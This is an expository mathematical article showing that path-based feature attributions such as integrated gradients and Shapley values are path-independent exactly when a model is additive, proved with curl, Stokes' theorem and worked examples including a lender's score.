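# When feature attributions do not depend on the path: additive models, curl and Stokes' theorem

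## Feature attribution as an integral along a path

A feature attribution assigns a number to each input of a predictive model, dividing the credit for a single output among them. If a network gives a photograph a score of 0.99 for "camera", the attribution gives each pixel a positive or negative share of that score. For a lender's model that rejects an application, it divides the low score among income, existing debts, years in the job and the model's other inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution from causal analysis, which examines how the prediction would change if somebody intervened on a feature.

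Path methods are a large family of attribution methods. They gradually change a reference input, such as an all-black image, into the input being explained, and add up each feature's share of the change in output along the way. The shares sum to the same total for every path. How that total is split among the features usually depends on the path, and is the same for every path exactly when the model's features do not interact.

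### Why a reference input is necessary

In a linear model, $f(x) = c + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, feature $i$ contributes its coefficient times its value, or times the difference between its value and some standard value. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) calls the linear definition canonical and adds that nonlinear models need a new one. In a deep network, the nearest thing to a coefficient is the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when only feature $i$ moves a little. The gradient is the list of all $n$ partial derivatives. An obvious first attempt at attribution is to multiply each feature's value by its partial derivative at the input in question.

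Attribution by the gradient at the input can fail even for a model with one feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays constant. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, even though the output is higher than at $x=0$.

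The same flatness occurs in working networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) reports tests on a 22-layer image classifier that labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it, yet blacking out those regions raised the score slightly, to 0.9966. In another test, the brightness of each of thirty random images was scaled from zero to its real value. For most of them, the score had levelled off by about a fifth of full brightness. The gradient at the original image is therefore taken where the score has almost stopped changing with brightness.

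Following $f$ along a whole path to the explained input avoids the problem of flat gradients. The path needs a starting point, called the reference input or, in much of the literature, the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) also give a separate reason for using a reference input, which is that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it, usually implicitly, with the case where the cause is absent. The reference input represents that absence. Common choices listed by Sarpong and Commey are the zero vector, the average of the data, samples from the training set, and something suited to the kind of input, such as a blurred copy of the image. With the reference input $x'$ and the explained input $x$ both fixed, the quantity to divide up is the difference $f(x) - f(x')$. Changing the reference input changes this difference and, in general, the shares. This choice is separate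 from the choice of path, and both endpoints stay fixed from here on.

### Adding up the change

Let a path run from $x'$ to $x$. Write $\gamma(t)$ for the position at time $t$, with $\gamma(0)=x'$ and $\gamma(1)=x$, and $\gamma_i(t)$ for the value of feature $i$ at that time. Now cut the path into a great many tiny steps. During one step feature $i$ moves by a small amount $dx_i$, and that movement changes the output by roughly $(\partial f/\partial x_i)\,dx_i$, with the derivative taken at the current position. Enter that amount in feature $i$'s account. Do the same for the other features, take the next step, and keep going until the path reaches $x$. In the limit of infinitely small steps, feature $i$'s account holds its path attribution:

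$$A_i^\gamma = \int_\gamma \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,dx_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt .$$

The attributions don't depend on how fast the path is traversed. A path that starts slowly and ends quickly gives the same attributions as one traversed at constant speed along the same route, because $\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$ is just the change in feature $i$. The route itself can change the attributions, because it determines where each derivative is evaluated.

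Completeness is the property that the accounts add up to the total change in output. The derivation takes two lines, and Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, give it in about that space. By the chain rule, the output's rate of change along the path is the sum of the features' separate effects:

$$\frac{d}{dt} f(\gamma(t)) = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t).$$

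Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The right side becomes the sum of the path attributions. The left side, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, becomes the output at the end minus the output at the start:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n A_i^\gamma = f(x) - f(x').$$

This is the gradient theorem, the fundamental theorem of calculus for curves, with its integrand split into components. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the path, so all path methods satisfy completeness, as Michiels and colleagues point out. Since these methods differ only in the path, we can't use completeness to choose between them.

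Completeness requires every part of the path to count exactly once. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) considers a variant that multiplies the integrand by a weight to emphasise some parts of the path over others, and completeness then generally fails. For example, take $f(x)=x^2$ from 0 to 1 with weight $2t$, which averages to one. The weighted integral is $\int_0^1 2t\cdot 2t\,dt = 4/3$, but the output changes by 1.

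The derivation also assumes that the derivatives exist along the path. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, define path attribution for continuous, piecewise smooth paths and require each partial derivative to exist at almost every moment along the path. Networks built from ReLUs have kinks. Crossing a kink at isolated moments does not affect the integral, but running along one can leave it undefined. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives the example of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ on the diagonal $x_1=x_2$, where neither partial derivative exists at any point, so the integral has no value. Smooth models avoid this problem, and the rest of this section uses only smooth models except in one example.

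### The straight line and the orderings

Two choices of path dominate in practice. The straight-line path changes all features in proportion, $\gamma(t) = x' + t(x-x')$, so that halfway through every feature is halfway to its final value. Each feature then moves at the constant rate $x_i - x_i'$, which comes out of the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt .$$

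This is integrated gradients, the method of the 2017 paper by Sundararajan and colleagues. Economists had the same formula decades earlier as the Aumann-Shapley method for sharing the cost of a joint project among the people who use it. A feature's attribution is its total change times its average partial derivative along the line. On the one-feature model above, between 0 and 2, the average slope is 1/2 and the change is 2, so the feature gets the full credit of 1, whereas the gradient at the endpoint gives it none. Lundstrom and colleagues mention that, because the formula multiplies by the feature's change, a black reference image gives exactly zero attribution to any black pixel in the photograph. This is a problem when the object in the photograph is itself black, such as a blackbird.

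A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that evaluating the gradient at 20 to 300 points was enough to come within 5% of the integral for most of their networks, and they used 100 to 1,000 points for a translation system. They advise developers to compare the sum of the attributions with the actual change in output, which should be equal by completeness, and to add points if the two differ.

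The other choice is an ordering path, which moves the features one at a time, in some order, from their reference values to their final values. Only one feature moves on each leg, so that feature gets the entire change in output over the leg and the others get zero. Calculating this change doesn't require an integral, since it is the model's output at the end of the leg minus its output at the start.

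With $n$ features there are $n!$ orders ($n$ factorial, the product of all whole numbers up to $n$) and therefore $n!$ ordering paths. Averaging a feature's attribution over all of them gives the interventional Shapley value. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, make this identification explicit and use it to put the Shapley value and integrated gradients on the same footing, as two ways of choosing paths. The usual textbook formula looks different:

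$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\Big],$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of features that leave out $i$, and $f(S)$ is the output when the features in $S$ have their final values and the others sit at the reference input. The two versions agree because the fraction is simply the proportion of orders in which the features of $S$, and no others, come before $i$. With three features, for instance, feature 1 comes first in two of the six orders, and the fraction for the empty set is $0!\,2!/3! = 1/3$.

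"Interventional" means that absent features take the reference value regardless of the values of the present ones. Sarpong and Commey contrast this with a conditional version, which averages the model's output over plausible values of the absent features, given the present ones. The two versions agree when the features are statistically independent and tend to differ otherwise. When there are many reference inputs, Ward and colleagues compute the attribution for each and take the mean.

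A 100 by 100 image has 10,000 features, so a single ordering path through it takes about 10,000 runs of the model. Averaging over orders repeats this for each order.

### The product of two features

Let $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$, with reference input (0, 0) and explained input (1, 1). When each input is 0 or 1, the function behaves like a lamp wired in series with two switches, which lights only when both are on. The output rises from 0 to 1, so there is one unit of credit to share between the features. The partial derivatives are $\partial f/\partial x_1 = x_2$ and $\partial f/\partial x_2 = x_1$, so the rate at which the output changes with either feature equals the current value of the other.

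If $x_1$ changes first, it goes from 0 to 1 while $x_2$ is still 0. The output does not change, so the attribution to $x_1$ is 0. Then $x_2$ goes from 0 to 1 with $x_1$ fixed at 1, and the output rises by 1, so the attributions are (0, 1). If $x_2$ changes first, the same reasoning gives (1, 0). On the straight line, both features equal $t$ at time $t$, so each has attribution $\int_0^1 t\,dt = 1/2$. The average over the two orderings is also (1/2, 1/2).

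Many other paths are possible. On the curve $(t, t^2)$, where $x_2$ lags behind $x_1$ until both reach 1, the attribution to $x_1$ is $\int_0^1 t^2\,dt = 1/3$ and the attribution to $x_2$ is $\int_0^1 t\cdot 2t\,dt = 2/3$.

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Attributions for $x_1x_2$ | Total | Attributions for $x_1+x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
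| $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Straight line | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Curve $(t, t^2)$ | (1/3, 2/3) | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |

In the product case, the attributions are areas in the unit square, with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis and $x_2$ on the vertical axis. The attribution of $x_1$ is $\int x_2\,dx_1$, the area under the path. The attribution of $x_2$ is the area between the path and the vertical axis. The two areas fill the square, so the attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires. Bending the path moves area from one attribution to the other.

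Cheng (2026) works out the same product between arbitrary endpoints in *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking*, a study of why a scoring formula puts one item above another. On a path from $(a,b)$ to $(c,d)$, changing $x_1$ first credits it with $b(c-a)$, its change times the other feature's starting value, while changing it last credits it with $d(c-a)$, which uses the other feature's final value. The straight line gives it the mean of these two credits, $\frac{b+d}{2}(c-a)$.

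For the sum $x_1 + x_2$, every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the attributions (1, 1), because both partial derivatives equal 1 everywhere and each feature changes by 1. Cheng proves the general linear case the same way. Each derivative is constant, so it comes out of the integral and leaves the coefficient times the feature's change. Some nonlinear functions also give the same attributions along every path. In $x_1^2 + x_2^3$, the effect of moving each feature depends only on that feature's own value, so every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) again gives (1, 1). The product's attributions depend on the path because the effect of moving one feature depends on the other's value.

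The product also illustrates the 5% figure for integrated gradients. With $m$ steps, and each derivative taken at the end of its step, the approximate attributions sum to $1 + 1/m$, which is 1.05 at 20 steps and about 1.003 at 300.

The straight line gives the same attributions as the average over orderings for the product, but not for every function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the counterexample $\min(x_1,x_2)$, the smaller of two features, from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Along the straight line, $x_1$ is always smaller, so it gets all the credit and the attributions are (1, 0). If $x_1$ changes first, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ moves, which gives (0, 1). The reverse order gives (1, 0), so the average is (1/2, 1/2). They call preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

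All of these paths are monotone, meaning that no feature moves away from its final value. Completeness also holds for non-monotone paths, but the attributions can be strange. For the product, for example, a path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) could go up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and back down. The feature $x_2$ has the same value at both ends, yet it receives −1 on the way down, while $x_1$ receives +1 on the way across. The total is 0, as completeness requires. Lundstrom and colleagues note that the formal definition in the 2017 paper leaves out monotonicity, although the paper's text and pictures assume it.

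### Conservative fields and curl

A vector field attaches an arrow to every point of a space. For a current in shallow water, the arrow at each point gives the direction and strength of the flow. A line integral adds up how much the current pushes along a route at each step, counting a push from behind as positive, a push from the front as negative and a push from the side as zero.

A field is conservative if this sum depends only on where the route starts and ends. The standard example is a field of arrows on a hillside, each pointing straight uphill and longer where the ground is steeper. The line integral along a trail is then the net height gained, so two walkers who start at the same car park and finish at the same summit gain the same height whatever trails they take, and a walker who returns to the start gains none. The gradient of a model is also conservative, with the model's output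 as the height. The attributions therefore sum to the difference in output between the two ends of the path, whichever path is taken, and this property is called completeness.

Curl measures path dependence near a point. If the field describes the velocity of water, a small paddle wheel turns where the curl is nonzero. In two dimensions, a field with horizontal component $P$ and vertical component $Q$ has curl $\partial Q/\partial x_1 - \partial P/\partial x_2$. This is the limit of the circulation around a small anticlockwise loop, divided by the area inside, as the loop shrinks to the point. A conservative field with smooth components has zero curl everywhere.

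For each feature, a path attribution integrates only that feature's component of the gradient. The attribution of $x_1$ is the line integral of a field that keeps the first component of the gradient and sets the others to zero. With three features, this field is $(\partial f/\partial x_1, 0, 0)$, which Ward and colleagues use for their own analysis. We call it the single-feature field of $x_1$. Each feature has its own such field, and these fields sum to the gradient.

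For the product $x_1x_2$, the single-feature field of $x_1$ is $(x_2, 0)$. Its arrows point right and get longer towards the top of the square. If the field were flowing water, a paddle wheel in it would turn clockwise, because the water would push harder on its upper edge than on its lower one. The curl is −1 at every point. The anticlockwise circulation around the unit square is also −1. The bottom edge contributes 0 because the arrows there have no length, the two sides contribute 0 because the arrows are perpendicular to them, and the top edge contributes −1 because the path runs against the arrows. This circulation is the difference between the two attributions of $x_1$ found earlier, 0 when it changes first and 1 when it changes last. The single-feature field of $x_2$ is $(0, x_1)$, whose arrows point up and get longer to the right. It has curl +1 and circulation +1 around the same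 square. The two circulations cancel when the fields are added, and the sum is the gradient $(x_2, x_1)$, which has zero curl.

The total of the attributions never depends on the path, because the full gradient of a smooth model is always conservative. A single feature's attribution is independent of the path only when that feature's own field is conservative. This holds for every feature only if the model is additive, meaning a constant plus a sum of functions of one feature each. The product of two features is not additive, and its attributions range from (0, 1) to (1, 0) depending on the path. The condition for path independence is sometimes stated as the model's gradient being curl-free, but taken literally this excludes no smooth model, including the product.

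## The proof that path-independence means no interactions

A feature's attribution doesn't depend on the path if it is the same on any two paths with the same endpoints. Stokes' theorem turns the difference between the attributions on two such paths into an integral over a surface stretched between them. The integrand is made of mixed partial derivatives, which measure interaction in a smooth model. The mixed partial derivative $\partial_{ij} f$ is the rate at which the effect of $x_i$, given by the partial derivative $\partial_i f$, changes as $x_j$ moves. For example, $\partial_{12} f$ is 1 everywhere for the product $x_1x_2$ and 0 everywhere for the sum $x_1+x_2$.

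### The calculation for three features

In three dimensions the curl is an arrow with three components, one for rotation about each axis. A field with components $(P, Q, R)$ has

$$\operatorname{curl}(P,Q,R) = (\partial_2 R - \partial_3 Q,\;\; \partial_3 P - \partial_1 R,\;\; \partial_1 Q - \partial_2 P).$$

Ward and colleagues apply this to the single-feature field of $x_1$, which is $F = (\partial_1 f, 0, 0)$. With $Q$ and $R$ both zero, only two derivatives of $P$ are left:

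$$\operatorname{curl} F = (0,\; \partial_{13} f,\; -\partial_{12} f).$$

For the product $x_1x_2$, the curl is $(0, 0, -1)$, which matches the −1 in the two-dimensional calculation. The interaction between $x_2$ and $x_3$ does not appear in the curl, so it does not affect the attribution to $x_1$.

Stokes' theorem relates the curl on a surface to the circulation around its edge. Cut the surface into tiny patches. The circulation around each patch is roughly the curl through it times its area. When we add up the patches, every interior edge occurs twice, once in each direction, and cancels. Only the outer edge remains:

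$$\oint_{\text{edge of } S} F\cdot dr = \iint_S (\operatorname{curl} F)\cdot n \, dS,$$

where $n$ is the arrow of length one perpendicular to the surface. The right side is the flux of the curl through $S$. If the fingers of the right hand curl in the direction of travel around the edge, the thumb gives the direction of $n$.

Now let the edge consist of two paths with the same endpoints, out along $\gamma_1$ and back along $\gamma_0$. The integral of $F$ on the way out is the attribution of $x_1$ along $\gamma_1$, and the return journey subtracts its attribution along $\gamma_0$. Therefore

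$$A_1^{\gamma_1} - A_1^{\gamma_0} = \iint_S \big(\partial_{13} f\; n_2 - \partial_{12} f\; n_3\big)\, dS .$$

Any surface with this edge will do, since the left side depends only on the edge.

For $f = x_1x_2x_3$, the credit $x_1$ gets between (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) depends on the order in which the features move. In the order 2, 1, 3, $x_1$ moves while $x_3$ is still 0, so it gets 0. In the order 2, 3, 1, it moves when both other features are 1, so it gets 1. The two paths share their first leg and then go around opposite sides of the cube's face where $x_2 = 1$. The arrow $n$ points along the $x_2$ axis, and $\partial_{13} f = x_2 = 1$ on the whole face, so the flux is 1, the same as the gap in credit. An interaction can make a feature's credit differ between two paths only if it is nonzero somewhere on the surface between them. The orders 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 enclose the face where $x_3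 = 0$, so $\partial_{12} f = x_3 = 0$ there, and $x_1$ gets 0 in both orders.

Ward and colleagues conclude that, for twice differentiable models with up to three features, the path is irrelevant if all the mixed partial derivatives are zero. They do not prove the converse.

### Why a curl-free gradient is not enough

It is true that additive models have curl-free gradients, but this doesn't single them out, since every smooth model has one. We can see why from the curls of the three single-feature fields:

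| Field | Curl |
|---|---|
| $(\partial_1 f, 0, 0)$ | $(0,\; \partial_{13} f,\; -\partial_{12} f)$ |
| $(0, \partial_2 f, 0)$ | $(-\partial_{23} f,\; 0,\; \partial_{12} f)$ |
| $(0, 0, \partial_3 f)$ | $(\partial_{23} f,\; -\partial_{13} f,\; 0)$ |
| Sum: the whole gradient | $(0, 0, 0)$ |

Each interaction appears with opposite signs in the fields of its two features. When the path changes, $x_2$ loses whatever attribution $x_1$ gains from their interaction. The cancellation requires only that $\partial_{12} f = \partial_{21} f$, which holds for any model with continuous second derivatives (Schwarz's theorem). *Drifting Fields are not Conservative* (2026) gives the same argument in any number of dimensions. In an additive model, the first three rows of the table are also zero.

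### Any number of features

Four features form six pairs, so the curl can no longer be written as a vector with four components. *Drifting Fields are not Conservative* defines it as a list of $n(n-1)/2$ numbers, one for each pair of coordinates. For an image with 10,000 pixels, the list has 49,995,000 entries. In the single-feature field of one pixel, at most 9,999 entries can be nonzero, one for each pair that includes that pixel.

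Differential forms are a more convenient notation for the same thing. A 1-form takes an arrow and returns a number. The basic example in Bryan's introductory notes is $dx_i$, which returns the $i$-th component of the arrow. Define

$$\omega_i = \partial_i f \, dx_i .$$

Given a small step, $\omega_i$ returns the step's $x_i$ component times the partial derivative with respect to $x_i$, which is the amount attributed to feature $i$ for that step. Feature $i$'s path attribution is the integral of $\omega_i$ along the path.

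A 2-form takes two arrows and returns a number. The one we need is written with a wedge,

$$(dx_j \wedge dx_i)(u, v) = u_j v_i - u_i v_j ,$$

and it has a simple meaning. The arrows $u$ and $v$ are two sides of a parallelogram, and the formula gives the area of the shadow that the parallelogram casts on the plane of $x_j$ and $x_i$, with a sign for the orientation. Exchanging $dx_j$ and $dx_i$ reverses the sign, and $dx_i \wedge dx_i = 0$.

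Finally, the operator $d$, the exterior derivative, turns a function into a 1-form and a 1-form into a 2-form. *Differential Forms Crash Course* describes it as the gradient, the curl or the divergence, depending on what it acts on. For a function, $dg = \sum_j \partial_j g\, dx_j$. For a 1-form, $d(g\,dx_i) = dg \wedge dx_i$. Applied to $\omega_i$ this gives

$$d\omega_i = \sum_{j\neq i} \partial_{ij} f \; dx_j \wedge dx_i ,$$

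where the term with $j = i$ drops out because $dx_i \wedge dx_i = 0$. With three features and $i=1$, the two terms are the two nonzero components of Ward and colleagues' curl.

In this notation Stokes' theorem is $\int_\Sigma d\omega = \int_{\partial\Sigma}\omega$ in any number of dimensions, where $\partial\Sigma$ is the edge of the surface $\Sigma$. Cheng uses it to get the general surface formula, which is part of Theorem 7.7 in that paper:

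$$A_i^{\gamma_1} - A_i^{\gamma_0} = \sum_{j\neq i} \int_\Sigma \partial_{ij} f \; dx_j \wedge dx_i .$$

The difference between the attributions that two paths give $x_i$ is a sum over the other features. Each feature contributes its interaction with $x_i$, weighted by the signed area of the projection of the surface between the paths onto the plane of the two features.

Cheng takes it as given that some surface spans the two paths. If each feature ranges over an interval, whatever the values of the others, so that the inputs fill a box, there is always one. Connect the points that the two paths reach at the same time by straight segments:

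$$\sigma(s,t) = (1-s)\,\gamma_0(t) + s\,\gamma_1(t).$$

A box contains the segment between any two of its points, so the surface stays inside it. For each fixed $s$, the curve $t \mapsto \sigma(s,t)$ is a path between the original endpoints, and as $s$ goes from 0 to 1 this path moves from $\gamma_0$ to $\gamma_1$.

The surface formula for this $\sigma$ needs no geometry, only integration by parts. Let $A(s)$ be the attribution of $x_i$ along the path at stage $s$. Differentiate it with respect to $s$:

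$$A'(s) = \int_0^1 \Big[\sum_j \partial_{ij} f\; \partial_s\sigma_j\; \partial_t\sigma_i + \partial_i f\; \partial_t\partial_s\sigma_i\Big] dt .$$

The sum comes from the change in the partial derivative, and the other term from the change in the step. Integrate the last term by parts in $t$. The boundary terms vanish because all the paths share their endpoints, so $\partial_s\sigma = 0$ at $t=0$ and $t=1$. What remains of that term is $-\int_0^1 \sum_j \partial_{ij} f\, \partial_t\sigma_j\, \partial_s\sigma_i\, dt$. The two contributions with $j=i$ cancel, and

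$$A'(s) = \int_0^1 \sum_{j\neq i} \partial_{ij} f\,\big(\partial_s\sigma_j\,\partial_t\sigma_i - \partial_t\sigma_j\,\partial_s\sigma_i\big)\, dt .$$

The bracket is $dx_j \wedge dx_i$ for the small patch with sides $\partial_s\sigma$ and $\partial_t\sigma$. Integrating over $s$ from 0 to 1 gives the surface formula.

We can check the formula on the product $x_1x_2$, for which the straight line gives $x_1$ a share of 1/2 and the curve $(t, t^2)$ gives it 1/3. Here $\sigma(s,t) = (t,\,(1-s)t + st^2)$, the mixed derivative is 1, and the bracket equals $t^2 - t$. Its integral is $1/3 - 1/2 = -1/6$, which matches the difference between the two shares. The region between the paths has area 1/6, and the sign is negative because the curve runs below the straight line, where $x_2$ is smaller and moving $x_1$ has less effect.

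### The equivalence and its proof

The rest of Cheng's theorem is the two-way statement. Let $f$ be twice continuously differentiable on an open box. For any one feature $x_i$, the following are equivalent:

1. Any two paths in the box with the same endpoints give $x_i$ the same attribution.
2. $\partial_{ij} f = 0$ throughout the box for every other feature $x_j$.
3. $\partial_i f$ depends only on $x_i$.

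And all the features have path-independent attributions if and only if the model is additive,

$$f(x) = c + g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_n(x_n).$$

Cheng uses the Poincaré lemma to prove the equivalence. The lemma is the standard result that, on a region without holes, any 1-form whose exterior derivative is zero is the derivative of some function. The proof below uses only ordinary calculus.

The easy direction is substitution. In an additive model, $\partial_i f = g_i'(x_i)$. Put this into the definition of the path attribution and use the chain rule:

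$$A_i^\gamma = \int_0^1 g_i'(\gamma_i(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt}\, g_i(\gamma_i(t))\, dt = g_i(x_i) - g_i(x_i').$$

The answer does not depend on the path, so statement 3 implies statement 1. The path can even go back and forth, because any stretch that $x_i$ covers twice in opposite directions cancels. The calculation doesn't involve second derivatives, surfaces or Stokes' theorem. It also works for a single feature in a model that is not additive as a whole, provided that $\partial_i f$ depends only on $x_i$. In that case, an antiderivative of $\partial_i f$ replaces $g_i$.

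Statement 2 implies statement 3 because the domain is a box. If $\partial_i f$ has zero derivative with respect to every feature other than $x_i$, it stays constant as we change those features one at a time. In a box, we can move between any two settings of those features this way without changing $x_i$ or leaving the domain, so $\partial_i f$ depends only on $x_i$.

To get from statement 1 to statement 2, suppose that $\partial_{ij} f$ is not zero at some point. We need two paths that disagree. Fix all features except $x_i$ and $x_j$ at their values at that point, and let $x_i$ go from $a$ to $a+h$ and $x_j$ from $b$ to $b+k$. If $x_i$ moves last, it gets $f(a+h, b+k) - f(a, b+k)$. If it moves first, it gets $f(a+h, b) - f(a, b)$. Subtract:

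$$\big[f(a+h,b+k) - f(a,b+k)\big] - \big[f(a+h,b) - f(a,b)\big] = \int_a^{a+h}\!\!\int_b^{b+k} \partial_{ij} f \; dx_j\, dx_i .$$

The left side is called the mixed difference of $f$ on the rectangle, which is the sum of the values at two opposite corners minus the sum of the values at the other two. The equality follows from applying the fundamental theorem of calculus twice. Since $\partial_{ij} f$ is continuous, it keeps the same sign on a small enough rectangle around the point, so the integral can't be zero. The two orders then give $x_i$ different attributions, which contradicts statement 1.

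For the last part of the theorem, suppose statement 3 holds for every feature. Then each $\partial_i f$ is a function of $x_i$ alone, and we let $g_i(x_i)$ be an antiderivative of it. All partial derivatives of $f - g_1 - \dots - g_n$ are zero, so this function is constant on the box, and $f$ is additive.

Substitution and small rectangles are enough to show whether the attributions depend on the path. Stokes' theorem also gives the size and sign of the difference in attributions between any two paths when a model has interactions. For instance, Ward and colleagues note that when the only interactions are products of two features, the change in attribution is proportional to the area between the paths.

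Statement 1 covers all endpoints in the box, but in practice an analyst has one reference input and one explained input. If the two inputs differ in every feature, every monotone path between them stays in the smaller box that has them at opposite corners. The argument with small rectangles still applies there, because a monotone path can run from the reference input to one corner of a rectangle, go around either way to the opposite corner, and continue to the explained input. So the attributions agree on all monotone paths between the two inputs if and only if the features do not interact inside the smaller box. Interactions outside it do not affect these attributions.

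It is not enough to compare the ordering paths. Take $f = x_1(1-x_1)x_2$ from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The function is zero at all four corners of the square, so both orders give (0, 0), and an analyst who compared them might conclude that there is no interaction. Yet the straight line gives

$$A_1 = \int_0^1 (1-2t)\,t\,dt = -\tfrac16, \qquad A_2 = \int_0^1 t(1-t)\,dt = \tfrac16 .$$

The mixed derivative is $1-2x_1$, which is positive in the left half of the square and negative in the right half. Its integral over the whole square is zero, but its integral over the triangle above the diagonal is positive because more of the triangle's area is on the left.

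### One feature at a time, and groups

A model need not be additive for some of its attributions to be path-independent. By the one-feature equivalence, $x_i$ has a path-independent attribution exactly when the model splits as

$$f(x) = g_i(x_i) + r(\text{the other features}),$$

where $r$ can contain any interactions among the others. To see this, take an antiderivative $g_i$ of $\partial_i f$, and subtract it from $f$. The remainder doesn't change with $x_i$, so on a box it is a function of the other features. In $x_1^2 + x_2x_3$, for example, $x_1$ gets the change in $x_1^2$ along every path, while $x_2$ and $x_3$ get shares of the change in $x_2x_3$ that vary with the path. There can't be only one path-dependent feature, because by completeness its attribution is the total change minus attributions that are all path-independent.

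The same approach works for groups. Suppose we only want to know how much credit $x_1$ and $x_2$ get together. Their combined field is $(\partial_1 f, \partial_2 f, 0)$, and adding the first two rows of the table of curls gives

$$(-\partial_{23} f,\; \partial_{13} f,\; 0).$$

The interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ has dropped out. For a group $G$ of any size, each pair inside the group contributes $\partial_{ij} f\,dx_j\wedge dx_i$ from one member and $\partial_{ij} f\,dx_i\wedge dx_j$ from the other, and these cancel. Only the pairs with one feature inside the group and one outside are left:

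$$d\Big(\sum_{i\in G}\omega_i\Big) = \sum_{i\in G}\,\sum_{j\notin G} \partial_{ij} f\; dx_j\wedge dx_i .$$

If all these derivatives are zero, then by the surface formula the group's summed attribution is path-independent. The proof of the converse again uses a small rectangle. We take an $x_i$ in the group and an $x_j$ outside it with a nonzero mixed derivative, and move only those two. No other member of the group moves, so the group's attribution changes by as much as $x_i$'s does.

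The condition on a group therefore means that the model is a function of the features in the group plus a function of the rest. The group's summed attribution is then the model's output with the group's features at their final values and the others at the reference input, minus its output at the reference input. Calculating this takes two evaluations of the model and no integral. For a group of one feature, this is the single-feature result. For the group of all features, the condition always holds because there are no other features to interact with, which is consistent with completeness.

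A lender's score might depend on the ratio of existing debts to income, with a separate bonus for years in the job:

$$f = 0.1 \times \text{years} - \frac{\text{debts}}{\text{income}} .$$

Suppose the reference applicant has an income of 40, debts of 10 (both in thousands) and 2 years in the job, and the applicant whose score we want to explain has an income of 20, debts of 15 and 5 years. The score falls from −0.05 to −0.25.

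| Path | Income | Debts | Income and debts together | Years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income before debts | −0.250 | −0.250 | −0.500 | +0.300 | −0.200 |
| Debts before income | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.500 | +0.300 | −0.200 |
| Straight line | −0.327 | −0.173 | −0.500 | +0.300 | −0.200 |

The position of "years" in the order makes no difference. An applicant could rely on the statement that income and debts together lowered the score by 0.5, whatever path the lender chose. But the split between the two depends on the path. Income lowered the score about twice as much as debts along the straight line, by the same amount in one of the orders, and three times as much in the other.

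### The only attribution for an additive model

So far we have compared path methods only with each other. There are also attribution methods that use no path, and they could in principle treat additive models differently. Ward and colleagues rule this out for any method that satisfies six axioms. Their Theorem 1 states that for an additive function the only such attribution is

$$A_i = g_i(x_i) - g_i(x_i') .$$

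The six axioms are efficiency (their name for completeness), sensitivity (a feature that changes the output gets some credit), invariance (models with the same outputs get the same attributions), linearity (attributions of a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their attributions), dummy (a feature the model does not depend on gets zero) and symmetry (the numbering of the features makes no difference). Some hold automatically for path methods. For instance, Sarpong and Commey observe that integrated gradients satisfies invariance because a partial derivative depends only on the model's inputs and outputs, not on how the model is written. Any other path method also satisfies invariance if we choose the path without looking inside the model.

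The proof needs only completeness, dummy, and additivity, which is the part of linearity that concerns sums. Additivity makes feature $i$'s attribution for $f$ the sum of its attributions for the pieces $c, g_1, \dots, g_n$. Dummy gives it zero for the constant and for every $g_j$ with $j \neq i$, since those pieces don't depend on $x_i$. For $g_i$, all the other features get zero for the same reason, so completeness gives feature $i$ the whole change, $g_i(x_i) - g_i(x_i')$. Moving a constant from one piece to another doesn't change the attributions, because constants cancel in the differences.

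All three axioms are needed. Without completeness, a method could give every feature zero. Without dummy, it could divide the total change equally among all features. Without additivity, it could divide the change equally among the features that the model depends on. For $x_1 + 2x_2$ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), this would give (3/2, 3/2) instead of (1, 2).

The argument does not use derivatives, so it also covers additive models with jumps, to which Stokes' theorem does not apply. However, it has no converse comparable to the one in Cheng's theorem. It gives the attribution for an additive model but does not measure how far attributions can differ when a model is not additive.

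*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) starts from the one-feature case and extends it to the tangent approximation of a model, the linear function with the same value and gradient as $f$ at a chosen point $x_0$. Linearity, completeness and a version of the dummy axiom force the attribution of feature $i$ for this approximation to be $\partial_i f(x_0)\,(x_i - x_i')$. Two methods that satisfy these axioms can therefore differ on $f$ only in how they divide the remainder, which is $f$ minus its tangent approximation.

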